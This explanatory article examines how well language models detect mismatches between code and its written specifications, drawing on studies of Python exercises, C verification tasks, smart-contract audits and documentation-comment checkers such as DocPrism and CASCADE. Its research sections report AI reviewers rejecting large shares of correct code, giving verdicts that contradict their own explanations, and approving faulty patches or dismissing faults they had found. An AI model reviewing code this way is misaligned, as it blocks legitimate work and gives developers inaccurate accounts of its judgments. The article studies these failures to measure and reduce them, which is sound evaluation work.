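# Can language models catch mismatches between natural-language specifications and code?

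## What it means for code to match a written specification

Most software comes with a description in ordinary language of what the code should do, which can be anything from a one-line comment to a standard of several hundred pages. The code can differ from this description, and for most of the history of programming only human readers could check whether it did. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can process both prose and code, and researchers and security firms have been testing how well they find mismatches between the two.

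Take an invented example, a function that pays digital tokens out of a shared account:

```
// A user may withdraw at most 100 tokens per day.
function withdraw(user, amount):
    require amount <= 100
    require amount <= balance[user]
    balance[user] = balance[user] - amount
    send amount to user
```

The code rejects any single withdrawal above 100 tokens, but it keeps no daily total, so a user can take out 100 tokens and then another 100 a minute later. The comment is a *specification*, which means any statement of what code should do. Code is a *mismatch* if it does something its specification rules out, as this function does, or fails to do something its specification requires.

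A checker, whether a person, a conventional tool or a language model, can report correct code as a mismatch (a *false alarm*) or pass a real mismatch as correct (a *missed mismatch*). Suppose 4 of a project's 20 commented functions don't match their comments, and a checker reports 5 functions, including 3 of those 4. Its *recall*, the share of real mismatches that it finds, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Its *precision*, the share of its reports that are real mismatches, is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

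Precision depends heavily on how common mismatches are. This checker raised false alarms on 2 of the 16 correct functions. On a project with 1,000 functions and the same 4 mismatches, the same error rates would give about 125 false alarms and 3 real reports, so precision would drop to a little over 2%. A checker therefore looks far better on a test set in which half the programs are faulty than it would on mature code. Both figures also depend on a *ground truth*, the set of answers that count as correct. Somebody has to compile it, and any mistake in it carries over into the score.

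### Kinds of written specification

Comments are the most familiar kind of specification and the least regular. In 2007, *iComment*, by Tan, Yuan and colleagues, reported about a million lines of comments in Linux, alongside five million lines of code. Some comments are exact, such as one in a Linux driver that requires the caller of a function to hold a particular lock, while others are a few vague words. Java comments are often more uniform because many programmers use Javadoc, a half-standardised format with a separate entry for each input and each error that a function can raise. But comments can't be run, so they easily go out of date when the code changes.

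Lists of promised properties are much more exact. A *property* is one checkable statement about a program, such as "only the owner can withdraw", and an *invariant* is a property that must hold at all times. *Formal verification of smart contracts*, a guide on the Ethereum blockchain's website, gives the example of a voting scheme in which users who have deposited nothing cannot vote. A property this narrow is either true or false of the code, but a list covers only the properties its writer thought of.

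Internet standards contain requirements of different strengths. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the words that mark these levels for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of these standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MAY marks a free choice. SHOULD allows an implementer to depart from a requirement for valid reasons after weighing the consequences, so code that ignores a SHOULD clause is not automatically a mismatch. A 2017 amendment by Barry Leiba restricts these meanings to words in capitals. It also notes that binding text need not use these words, so a search for MUST will not find every requirement.

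Protocol documents specify how separately written programs must behave to work together. They tend to define message formats and formulas exactly, but they more often use ordinary prose for rules about the order of steps or what to do when something fails. A reader may need to combine several distant passages to work out one requirement.

White papers, in which the founders of a blockchain project describe it to prospective buyers, are usually the loosest specifications. In *Coin-Operated Capitalism*, Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) compared the promises behind fifty of the largest token sales of 2017 with the projects' code. Among the projects whose code they could read, 36 had promised vesting, a lock that stops insiders from selling their tokens early. They found no such lock in the code of 25 of these projects.

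Even loosely written marketing documents can contain exact numbers. The documents for Kin, a token from the messaging company Kik, gave a release schedule detailed enough to show how many tokens the project's foundation would still have locked away on a given day in 2019 (about 4.6 trillion). Cohney and colleagues found code for the vesting of Kik's own share but none for the foundation's. They were cautious about drawing conclusions from such gaps, because marketing documents often left open how a project would carry out a promise, and a company can also bind itself through its charter or an ordinary contract.

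### Contradiction, silence, ambiguity and error

The withdrawal function plainly contradicts its comment. Text and code can also fail to match because the text leaves something out, is ambiguous, or is itself wrong. Comparing the two can establish only a contradiction, and it does not show which one to correct.

When text and code disagree, developers quite often correct the text. In 2012 Tan, Marinov and colleagues, in *@tComment*, reported mismatches between Javadoc comments and Java code to the programmers responsible. In the first five fixes, the programmers changed the comment four times and the code once. Occasionally the parties agree in advance which version takes precedence. Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity* describes The DAO, an investment fund built entirely from code, to which more than 11,000 people contributed over $150 million. Its terms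 gave the code precedence over any explanation on its website, so a contradiction between the two would be a defect in the explanation.

It is harder to judge whether code matches a specification when the specification doesn't cover something the code does. The comment on the withdrawal function does not mention who may change the limit, so code that lets the project's founder raise it to a million tokens breaks no stated rule. Buyers of real tokens have faced a similar problem. Cohney and colleagues studied fifty projects and found twelve whose code allowed later changes to the token's rules. Eight of those twelve had not disclosed this in their marketing.

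*Breaking the Myth* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) gives a more everyday example, a Java method that inserts text into a web page. According to its comment, the method produces formatted HTML, the language of web pages. The method must also replace characters such as "<" with harmless codes, or a browser may treat the text as part of the page's instructions, but the comment doesn't mention this. If the replacement were missing, an experienced programmer or a good model might well object, but the objection would be based on general knowledge of web pages rather than on the comment.

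When a specification is ambiguous, whether code matches it depends on how it is read. "Per day" could mean a calendar day or any period of 24 hours, and code that resets the total at midnight satisfies the first reading but violates the second. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, give the example of a function that merges overlapping ranges of numbers. A note in the function requires the ranges to be "sorted before merging". Sorting by starting point or by end point would fit the note, but the algorithm needs the ranges sorted by starting point, and the code sorts them by end point.

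Very short phrases can be just as ambiguous. In Java, "null" stands for a missing value. A comment reading "null means default" may mean that the function substitutes a default value, or that it responds in its default way, by raising an error. Tan and colleagues found that even "not null" had several possible readings. It could mean that the function must raise an error when the value is missing, or that the caller must supply a value and the function may do anything if the caller doesn't.

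Code can also match a specification that is itself wrong. If the team wanted a daily limit of 1,000 tokens but typed 100 in the comment, code that enforced 100 would match the comment and still be wrong. Tan and colleagues describe a comment in the code of Mozilla, the browser project, that gave the wrong command for releasing a piece of memory. Code in another file followed the comment and so contained a bug. Standards have the same problem on a larger scale. Serious weaknesses in WPA2, the protocol that secured modern Wi-Fi networks, became public in 2017. The weaknesses were in the standard itself, so a device that implemented it correctly was probably vulnerable.

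In these harder cases, neither the text nor the code contains the intention behind it. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) treats a user's intention as a set of acceptable programs and notes that there is no direct way to test whether a given program belongs to the set. Translating the user's request into mathematics does not solve this, because anything missing from the translation is probably missing from the request too, so comparing the two will not reveal the gap. *Intent Formalization* (2026) likewise argues, on practical grounds, that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right.

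Going by the letter of the comment, a report about the missing HTML replacement is a false alarm, though a maintainer might be glad to have it. Whoever sets the ground truth has to decide whether to count it as one, and the checker's precision depends on that decision.

### Pattern search, testing and formal verification

Most automated security tools don't use the written specification. They search for patterns that are dangerous in nearly any program, such as a sum that grows too large for the space reserved for it. The withdrawal function contains no such pattern. Its only fault is that it breaks a rule specific to one project, which a tool can't detect without being given the rule.

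*Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, examined bugs from 2021 and 2022 that could cost users money, and most were faults of this kind. The tools of the time could not detect about 80% of the bugs studied, largely because nobody had written down the relevant properties in a form the tools could check. One example is a token called Redacted Cartel. Token owners could permit someone else to spend a set number of their tokens, but the transfer function updated that permission using the wrong person's entry, so an outsider could gain permission to spend tokens that were not theirs. The line looks unremarkable to anyone who does not know what the permission is for, and the bug went unnoticed through several rounds of review before an ethical hacker reported it and earned $560,000.

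*SmartInv* (2024) concludes that a tool for finding such bugs has to read source code together with the rules in its documentation. According to *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), 38.1% of auditors in an earlier survey called the older tools unhelpful, and false alarms could make up more than 90% of the tools' warnings.

Testing does take account of what a particular program is for, because a tester runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A test that withdraws 100 tokens twice in one day would expose the fault in the example, but only if somebody had read the comment and worked out that the second withdrawal should fail. Tests also cover only the inputs that somebody tries.

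Formal verification removes that second limit. It uses mathematical proof to show that, for every possible input, a program satisfies a *formal specification*, which is written in a mathematical language that a tool can check. But *Formal verification of smart contracts* warns that a badly written specification can hide a flaw and leave the developer believing that the program has none. Few projects have a formal specification, since writing one takes time and expertise.

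Testing and formal verification both start after someone has turned an intention, usually recorded in prose, into exact tests or formal statements. That step can be useful in itself. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019), a study of professional security reviews, reports that understanding which invariants should hold is often enough to alert a person to a flaw. A language model can try to write the tests or formal statements from the prose, or it can judge the code against the prose directly.

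### Why so much of the evidence concerns smart contracts

A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It holds and moves assets according to its code, which developers often cannot change after deployment. Mistakes can therefore be more expensive than in ordinary software. As Zhang and colleagues point out, when a function in a smart contract computes the wrong number, somebody often loses money.

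Developers pay for an *audit* before release, a security review that produces a list of findings ranked by severity. A firm may carry it out, or a platform such as Code4rena may run it as a contest. The contests that Zhang and colleagues examined were open to anyone, lasted three to seven days and offered prize money of between $20,000 and $1 million. Experienced judges and the project's developers then confirmed the valid reports, merged duplicates and rated each bug low, medium or high. On Code4rena, only a high rating meant users could lose assets. Other auditors define the ratings differently, so counts of "high-severity" findings are not always comparable.

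A finding also depends on the *threat model*, the stated assumptions about who may attack a system and which parts are trusted. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker with no special privileges. They excluded thefts by a contract's own owner, attacks that lure users into a trap, and attacks that involve components outside the blockchain. Of the 462 high-risk contest bugs they collected, 341 fell within this scope.

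This field is unusually convenient for research on checkers. The code is often public, as are many audit reports, which list known flaws. Losses can be measured in money, and the 28 attacks in the same study cost more than $265 million in the first half of 2022. After a theft, security researchers or the project itself often publish a *postmortem*, an account of how it happened. But a model may have been trained on the audit report and repeat its findings rather than detect the flaws itself, and the reports leave out any flaws the auditors missed.

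### Comment checkers before language models

Automated tools compared comments with code well before language models could, and they succeeded by covering only very narrow subjects. iComment (2007) learned from hand-labelled examples to extract rules about locks and function calls from comments, then checked the code for violations. In Linux, Mozilla and two other large programs it found 60 mismatches, which Tan and colleagues classified as 33 bugs and 27 bad comments; 38.8% of its reports were false alarms. @tComment (2012) covered only missing values in Java. If a word such as "not" or "never" appeared within three words of "null", the tool inferred that the function should raise an error, then generated random tests to check whether it did. It found 29 mismatches in seven projects. Later systems, reviewed in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024),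 used neural networks trained to flag a comment as outdated when a programmer changed the code beneath it. A general-purpose language model can compare a comment with code without a separate set of rules for locks or missing values. An *agent*, a language model that reads files, runs tools and works through many steps on its own, can also open the other files on which the comment's meaning depends.

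## Short functions judged against their descriptions

The simplest test of a language model as a checker is to show it a short function with its description and ask whether the two match. Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen of the University of Sydney ran this test in two papers. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) gave three models only correct code and counted how often they rejected it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models and added a faulty version of every function, so it also counted the mismatches they missed.

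The more than 700 tasks came from three public collections of small Python exercises: HumanEval, MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) and QuixBugs. Each task has a short description, a reference solution treated as correct, and a faulty version. One task is to write a function that counts the digits of a number. The correct code removes one digit at a time until it reaches 0. The faulty code stops at 12, so it counts too few digits in 12345. The models could read the description and the code but could not run anything.

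Jin and Chen used three prompts. The bare prompt asked only for a yes or no, a longer one asked for a verdict and a short explanation, and the full prompt asked for a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and corrected code. Asking for an explanation mostly made the models reject more code, whether or not the code was faulty.

| Model | HumanEval, bare question | HumanEval, full prompt | MBPP, bare question | MBPP, full prompt |
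|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 74.3% |

The table gives false alarms as a share of the correct functions. Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive result, so they call false alarms "false negatives" and missed mismatches "false positives". GPT-4o rejected 184 correct MBPP solutions when asked the bare question and 451 with the full prompt.

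Most models missed mismatches much less often than they raised false alarms, and misses usually fell as false alarms rose. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 2.44% of the faulty functions with the bare question and 0.61% with the full prompt. The full prompt led it to catch three more of the 164 faulty functions and reject 16 more correct ones.

Mistral Small did not always fit this pattern. Asking it for an explanation lowered its false alarm rate on HumanEval from 35.9% to 31.1% but raised its rate of missed mismatches from 6.7% to 14.6%. On QuixBugs, a set of 40 classic algorithms, it judged 40% of the faulty programs correct when it wasn't asked for an explanation.

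### Why the models rejected correct code

The order of the steps in the full prompt may be part of the explanation. A model such as GPT-4o, which does no private reasoning before it answers, writes its verdict before its analysis, so the analysis can't improve the verdict. The request for an analysis can still affect the verdict. Two of the three steps begin "If your answer was NO", which may suggest that there is a fault to find. Jin and Chen accept that some of the effect may come from a longer prompt implying a stricter standard, rather than from worse reasoning.

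In the 2025 paper, Jin and Chen had already tried two prompts that put the analysis first and dropped the request for a fix. In one, they told the model to list the requirements in the description and check the code against each. In the other, they told it to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two. Comparing summaries cut GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval from 47.6% to 14.6%. Most of the other changes were smaller, and a few made the results worse. Listing requirements, for example, raised GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on MBPP from 36.3% to 51.7%. This experiment also included no faulty code, so a prompt that led a model to approve everything would have got a perfect score.

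AI judges are similarly sensitive to wording in other tasks. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), hints in the prompt overturned correct verdicts, and hints towards severity generally did more damage than those towards leniency.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code by their main complaint. Supposed logic errors made up 48.2%, often with no example of an input on which the code would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement not in the description, 13.2% were about a supposed boundary error (such as "less than" where the code needed "at most"), and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the description. Complaints about speed or style were rare. Jin and Chen suggest requiring a model to cite the clause that the code violates and to give an input along with the wrong output it produces. A developer could then test many of these claims in seconds.

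Some explanations did not support their verdicts. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare the two, and it found 61 contradictions among its own answers. In 93% of these, GPT-4o had answered no but given reasons why the code was right. In most of Gemini's contradictions, it answered yes and then described faults in the code.

When a model correctly rejected faulty code, its explanation usually gave the right symptom but often the wrong cause. With the full prompt on HumanEval, Claude's explanations matched the recorded symptom 97.5% of the time and the recorded type of fault 65.0% of the time. The second figure may understate how well the explanations identified faults. For the digit-counting function, a model described the fault as missing logic, while the benchmark labelled it a wrong value, but the model correctly pointed to the stopping condition and a programmer could have repaired the function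 from its explanation.

### What the error rates would mean for a real project

Half the functions in this experiment were faulty, far more than in most finished software. With that share, Claude Sonnet 4.5's HumanEval error rates under the full prompt would mean that 73% of the functions it rejected were faulty. If only 50 of a project's 1,000 functions were faulty, the same error rates would lead it to reject 342 of the 950 correct functions (36.0%) and practically all of the 50 faulty ones, so only about 13% of the functions it rejected would be faulty.

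The bare question would produce about 249 false alarms and 49 real reports, a precision of 16%. The full prompt therefore finds roughly one more faulty function, but somebody has to check 93 more false alarms. That could be worthwhile for a smart contract holding millions of dollars, but it wouldn't be for most everyday code.

Jin and Chen also tried to remove false alarms by running the model's own fix. When a model rejects a function and supplies a corrected version, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description. The filter overturns the rejection if both versions pass and behave alike, or if the original passes and the fix fails. The rejection stands if the original fails and the fix passes. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and gives the model up to two more rounds.

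The filter reduced the five models' average false alarm rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. Claude's false alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, while its rate of missed mismatches rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. At Claude's filtered rates, the project with 1,000 functions would get about 83 false alarms, and 37% of the reported mismatches would be real.

These gains probably would not carry over to ordinary projects. The reference solutions already pass the benchmark's tests, so the filter partly relies on knowing the correct answers. A team with tests that good could run them on its code instead of asking a model to judge it.

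In practice, a model could write tests from the description, and a small experiment suggests that such tests can work well on short functions. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests from the specifications of five new functions, including one that converts a time to minutes. The tests exposed the fault in 57 of 60 trials on faulty code and raised no false alarms in 30 trials on correct code. On six more tasks, where outside standards and conventions settle the unusual cases, the tests exposed the fault in all 87 trials on faulty code and raised no false alarms in 15 trials on correct code.

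### The opposite imbalance in C programs

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, found that models were much more likely to miss a fault than to report one that didn't exist. The researchers gave 14 models 500 tasks from SV-COMP 2025, a competition for formal verification tools. Each task consists of a C program of up to 400 lines and one property, such as always ending or never writing outside its own memory. The property held in half the tasks, according to the competition's records.

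In one run through all the tasks, the models passed 1,069 violations as correct, about 31% of the violated properties, and raised 148 false alarms, about 4% of the properties that held. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, found 92.0% of violations on average over four runs. Four of the fourteen models found fewer than half.

One of the programs takes an arbitrary whole number and subtracts 2 until it reaches 0. An odd number skips 0. The program's integers cannot be negative, so subtracting 2 from 1 wraps around to the largest value that fits, which is also odd, and the loop never ends. Mistral Large 3's answer mentioned the wrap-around but then asserted that the sequence must eventually reach 0.

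The two studies disagree even about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both tested, so the choice of models does not explain the disagreement. On the C programs, it raised false alarms on 5.1% of the properties that held and missed 15.8% of the violations. On HumanEval, with the bare question, its false-alarm rate was 26.2% and its miss rate was 2.4%.

Program length can explain many of the missed violations, but not why false alarms were rare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 84.2% of violations overall but only 67.7% in programs of more than 100 lines. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, found 90.0% in programs of up to 25 lines and 32.1% in those of 101 to 200 lines. Most models raised few false alarms at every length, including in programs as short as the Python exercises.

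The prompts also differed. Bayer and colleagues defined each property at length, asked for a step-by-step reading of the code before the verdict, and told the model to pass code that had other problems as long as the property held. The last instruction probably prevents many of the complaints that Jin and Chen recorded, but it may also have encouraged models to excuse real violations. Claude Opus 4.7, which classified the missed violations, judged that in 27% of them the model had identified the fault and then dismissed it. For instance, Devstral 2 pointed out that one program writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte space, but called this acceptable because the extra byte would not crash the program. In 44% of the missed violations, the model never considered the input or sequence of events that triggers the violation.

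The tasks probably account for much of the remaining difference. "The program always ends" leaves little room for invented requirements, whereas a short description of a Python function often omits how to handle unusual inputs, so a model can object to whatever the code does with them. Faults are also harder to find in the C programs, which come from a competition meant to challenge specialised tools. Many of the faults in the Python exercises are a single wrong value or operator in a few lines of code. Neither study varied these factors separately, so the size of each effect is unknown.

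Bayer and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to find more violations. They used 3,208 records of proven bugs produced with symbolic execution, which follows a program's possible paths for whole classes of inputs at once. With this training and room to reason at length before answering, the model detected 67.3% of violations, up from 49.4%. This suggests that many misses come from weak reasoning about how code runs, and not only from a readiness to approve it.

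Accuracy on properties that held fell from 90.7% to 78.0%, mostly because the model more often ran out of space before reaching a verdict. False alarms barely changed among the answers it completed. Training on the same C files without the records lowered detection to 40.2%.

### Flawed answer keys

HumanEval and MBPP date from 2021, and their solutions are widely available online, so the models that Jin and Chen tested had probably seen them in training. Remembering a solution should help a model recognise correct code, so it is a poor explanation for why the models rejected so much of it. It could partly explain why they so rarely missed mismatches, since a faulty version would be easier to spot if the model remembered the original.

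A more serious problem is that some of the reference solutions may be wrong. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) reports a pilot on 40 HumanEval and 60 MBPP problems, the closest thing to a repeat of Jin and Chen's experiment using newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 judged the code by majority vote and caught nearly all the faulty code. With the same models and prompt, they raised false alarms on 5.0% of the HumanEval solutions and 41.7% of the MBPP solutions.

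Kadaboina examined the rejected MBPP solutions and concluded that some contained real defects that the benchmark's tests did not catch. Rejecting those solutions counts as a false alarm only because the benchmark wrongly labels them correct. MBPP descriptions are also usually a single sentence, so a solution can fit one reading and violate another. Jin and Chen's HumanEval figures are therefore a more reliable measure of how often models reject correct code.

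Kadaboina's pilot also has weaknesses. One person judged the disputed solutions, and the problems used to choose the prompt overlapped with the test problems, which probably made the results look better. The results depended heavily on the choice of model. Haiku 4.5 alone raised false alarms on 27.5% of the HumanEval solutions and 66.7% of the MBPP solutions, about as many as the models in the earlier study.

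Jin and Chen's figures also vary. With the bare question on HumanEval, GPT-4o's false alarm rate was 47.6% in the 2025 paper and 26.2% in the 2026 paper. Claude's rate with the full prompt was 36.0% in the main results and 46.0% in the filter experiment. This ten-point gap is unexplained and as large as the full prompt's effect on Claude, so that effect may only reflect variation between experiments. GPT-4o's 47-point increase on the same benchmark is much too large to explain this way.

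### Newer models on larger code

Jin and Chen's five models are no longer among the leading ones, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of late 2026. Researchers have tested newer models on changes to whole projects, where a request of a few hundred words may replace the short description. In most of these tests, the models accepted wrong code more often than they rejected correct code.

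*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested judges on patches (proposed fixes) that 35 AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from Python projects. GPT-6 Sol accepted 40.0% of the failed patches from the median agent and rejected 22.2% of the successful ones. With differences between tasks accounted for, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Faults left by a capable programmer are presumably harder to spot than faults planted in a textbook exercise.

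Models still differ in whether they tend to accept wrong code or reject correct code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models review code that AI agents had submitted as finished. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same agent had written for the same request, and the reviewers could write and run their own tests. Seven of the models, including all four from Anthropic, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were far stricter and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Across all ten models, 53% of the verdicts were correct.

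This test was unusually hard. The agents had already checked the code and believed it was correct, and some implementations counted as wrong because they broke older features, which the new request might not have mentioned.

More effort by the model helps, but only up to a point. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as reviewers of 90 patches for Django, a web framework. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model did better at any setting. The models rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews, possibly because the prompt told them to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

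Here too, the labels are open to question. Shen and colleagues counted a patch as wrong mainly if it passed the benchmark's original tests but failed a stricter set derived from Django's official fix. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem report may not require the behaviour that the stricter tests check, so a reviewer who accepted one of them may have missed nothing in the text. The false alarms may not be mistakes either, since most were objections to behaviour that the official fix shares.

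## Documentation comments checked against the code they describe

Comments in working software are harder to check than descriptions of textbook exercises because they leave out much of what the code does, and the behaviour they describe often depends on other functions. The second difficulty is easy to see in startsWithAny, a method in the Java utility library Apache Commons Lang.

The method takes text and a list of possible beginnings, and returns true if the text starts with any of them. According to its Javadoc comment, it ignored case, so "HELLO World!" should have counted as starting with "hell", but the method returned false. The mismatch isn't visible in the method's own few lines, because they pass each comparison to another method, startsWith, and the comparison itself happens several calls further down.

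Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, about this method. It usually answered no when asked whether the comment and the code were inconsistent, but it sometimes also answered no when asked whether they were consistent, and in one case it correctly guessed that startsWith is case-sensitive.

### Why a plain prompt reports nearly every function

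For *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) collected 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular open-source projects, five each in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, reported inconsistencies in 90% to 97% of the functions, depending on the language and the prompt. GPT-4.1 reported them in 82% to 91%. Jin and Chen's models also rejected too much correct code, but much of the over-reporting in *DocPrism* has a specific cause.

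A comment is shorter than the code because it leaves things out, and the models reported these omissions. For example, a function in Tesseract, a text-recognition program, moves to the start of a list before it fetches an item, but its comment doesn't mention this step. Xu and colleagues call such an omission an "under-promise". Someone who uses the function doesn't need to know about the step, and the code breaks no stated rule.

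The researchers wanted only reports of comments that were wrong. Some comments describe behaviour that the code lacks, which the researchers call an "over-promise". According to its comment, one function in pandas, a Python data analysis library, records each successful use of a faster calculation library, but it only changes a test setting and empties the record. Other comments directly contradict the code. In Hoppscotch, a TypeScript tool, a comment describes a function's result as the highest position number plus one, but the code returns the number without adding one.

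Telling the model to leave out under-promises hardly helped. On 52 Python functions that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, Llama still reported 98% of the functions when the prompt defined the three categories and ruled out under-promises. DocPrism instead gives the model a form to fill in. The model first summarises the comment and the code, then answers a yes-or-no question about each category and lists examples under every yes. An ordinary program deletes the list of under-promises and shows the developer the rest. Because the form has a place for complaints about missing detail, the model doesn't have to suppress them.

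Asking separate questions mattered as well as deleting the under-promises. Xu and colleagues also tried having the model categorize each complaint and then deleting the under-promises. Two versions of this approach reported 48% and 39% of the 52 functions, partly because the model labelled some under-promises as contradictions. With the form, the share fell to 14%.

Precision on the 52 functions rose from 12% with the earlier prompt to 71% with DocPrism. These percentages rest on very few cases, since the 71% corresponds to five correct reports out of seven and the set contains only six real mismatches. The paper gives DocPrism's recall as 71%, but its other figures fit a recall of 83%, or five of the six mismatches.

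DocPrism flagged 337 functions (17%) in the full sample, and 211 of them had a real mismatch, a precision of 63%. Precision ranged from 56% in C++ to 70% in TypeScript. Xu and colleagues checked only the flagged functions, so the tool's recall on this sample is unknown. One person judged most of the reports while able to see the tool's explanation, which may have made weak reports more convincing. Two of the researchers independently judged 200 of the flagged functions and mostly agreed.

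At least 11% of the functions therefore had a comment that did not match the code, even in popular and actively maintained projects. Some of these mismatches would not mislead anyone about what the program does, since nearly a quarter of the confirmed reports concerned names, types, or missing or unused parameters.

Almost half of the false alarms came from misreadings. The comment on one Tesseract function mentions another routine that programmers should use alongside it, and the model flagged the function for not implementing this. Another 35% arose because the model did not have the code of a function that the checked code relied on. In Requests, a Python library for web traffic, a function with the comment "Pretty-print the bug information as JSON" prints the output of another function, info(). The model flagged the connection between info() and bug information as unclear. With startsWithAny,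 the missing code hides a real mismatch rather than causing a false alarm.

### Running tests written from the comment

A tool that runs the code doesn't have to guess what the functions out of view do. Kiecker and colleagues built one, also called CASCADE, which generates executable checks from a comment and works as follows:

1. A model lists the behaviours that the comment describes and writes a test for each. It sees the rest of the class, such as its other methods, so that the tests can run.
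2. The tool runs the tests on the existing code. If they all pass, or if they still don't compile after three attempts at repair, it reports nothing.
3. If any test fails, the model writes a new version of the method from the comment, without seeing the old body.
4. The tool runs the same tests on the new version. It reports a mismatch if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new, and no test does the reverse.

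For startsWithAny, a test with "HELLO World!" and "hell" fails on Apache's code and passes on a new version that ignores case. If the model had misread the comment and written a test requiring the text to start with every item on the list, that test would fail on both versions and the tool would disregard it. If the new version were faulty and always returned true, it would fail some test that the old code had passed, and the tool would report nothing.

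The safeguard is weaker when the comment is vague, because the same model writes both the tests and the new code and may make the same wrong assumption in both. Kiecker and colleagues traced both false alarms in their main balanced test to this problem.

That evaluation used 71 Java methods, each paired once with a comment that developers later corrected and once with the corrected comment. CASCADE found 15 of the 71 mismatches and raised 2 false alarms. If it had reported every method that failed a test, without writing a new version, it would have found 41 and raised 27 false alarms. Most of the misses came from tests that did not compile or never tried the relevant input.

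Kiecker and colleagues compared CASCADE with asking the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, directly, and with two detectors trained for this task, DocChecker and C4RLLaMA. They also added methods whose comments were presumably correct, so that only one method in ten had a mismatch.

| Method | Recall | Precision, half mismatched | Precision, one in ten mismatched | Finds where it accepted the corrected comment |
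|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are they consistent?" | 67% | 53% | 15% | 26% |
| "Is there an inconsistency?" | 54% | 56% | 10% | 37% |
| At least three of four prompts agree | 37% | 61% | 17% | 69% |
| DocChecker, line by line | 96% | 49% | 10% | 0% |
| C4RLLaMA, line by line | 41% | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| CASCADE | 21% | 88% | 39% | 87% |

The last column matters because a checker can reject a faulty comment for the wrong reason. When Kiecker and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini whether comment and code were consistent, it rejected two-thirds of the faulty comments. In about three-quarters of those cases, it also rejected the comment after the developers had corrected it, so many of its rejections were probably based on something other than the actual fault.

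Even CASCADE's precision dropped to 39% when mismatches were rarer, and it was similar in real projects. Earlier versions of the tool checked 7,756 functions across nine Java, C# and Rust projects and flagged 74 mismatches. Kiecker and colleagues confirmed 30 of these, a precision of 41%. They considered 17 of the 30 too minor to pass on, so they reported only 13 of the original 74 to the developers. Ten of those have since been fixed.

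These runs mostly used GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model than the one in the main test, which may have lowered the precision. But the published counts cover only nine of the 34 projects the researchers tried, and each of those nine had at least one real mismatch. If the tool raised false alarms in the other 25, its overall precision was lower than 41%. The paper also describes startsWithAny as one of the tool's finds, but a user had already reported the error to Apache Commons Lang in *StringUtils#startsWithAny has error in Javadoc*, and the developers fixed it in version 3.5.

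### How the test sets are built

Labelling comments by hand is slow. Xu and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes for each reported function, even with the tool pointing to the suspected conflict. Larger datasets therefore take their labels from project histories. *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code* (2020), by Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues, introduced the best-known of these datasets, with 40,688 examples from 1,518 Java projects.

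Each example in the dataset comes from a change in which a programmer edited a method's code, and it pairs the old comment with the new code. The pair counts as a mismatch if the programmer also edited the comment in that change, on the assumption that the old comment no longer fit. Otherwise, it counts as a match.

Both assumptions can fail. If a programmer only rewords a comment, the old version is labeled a mismatch even though it was never wrong, and if a programmer forgets to update a comment, a real mismatch is labeled a match. Xu and colleagues report that when the dataset's creators checked a sample by hand, 26% to 28% of the mismatch labels and 8% to 12% of the match labels were wrong.

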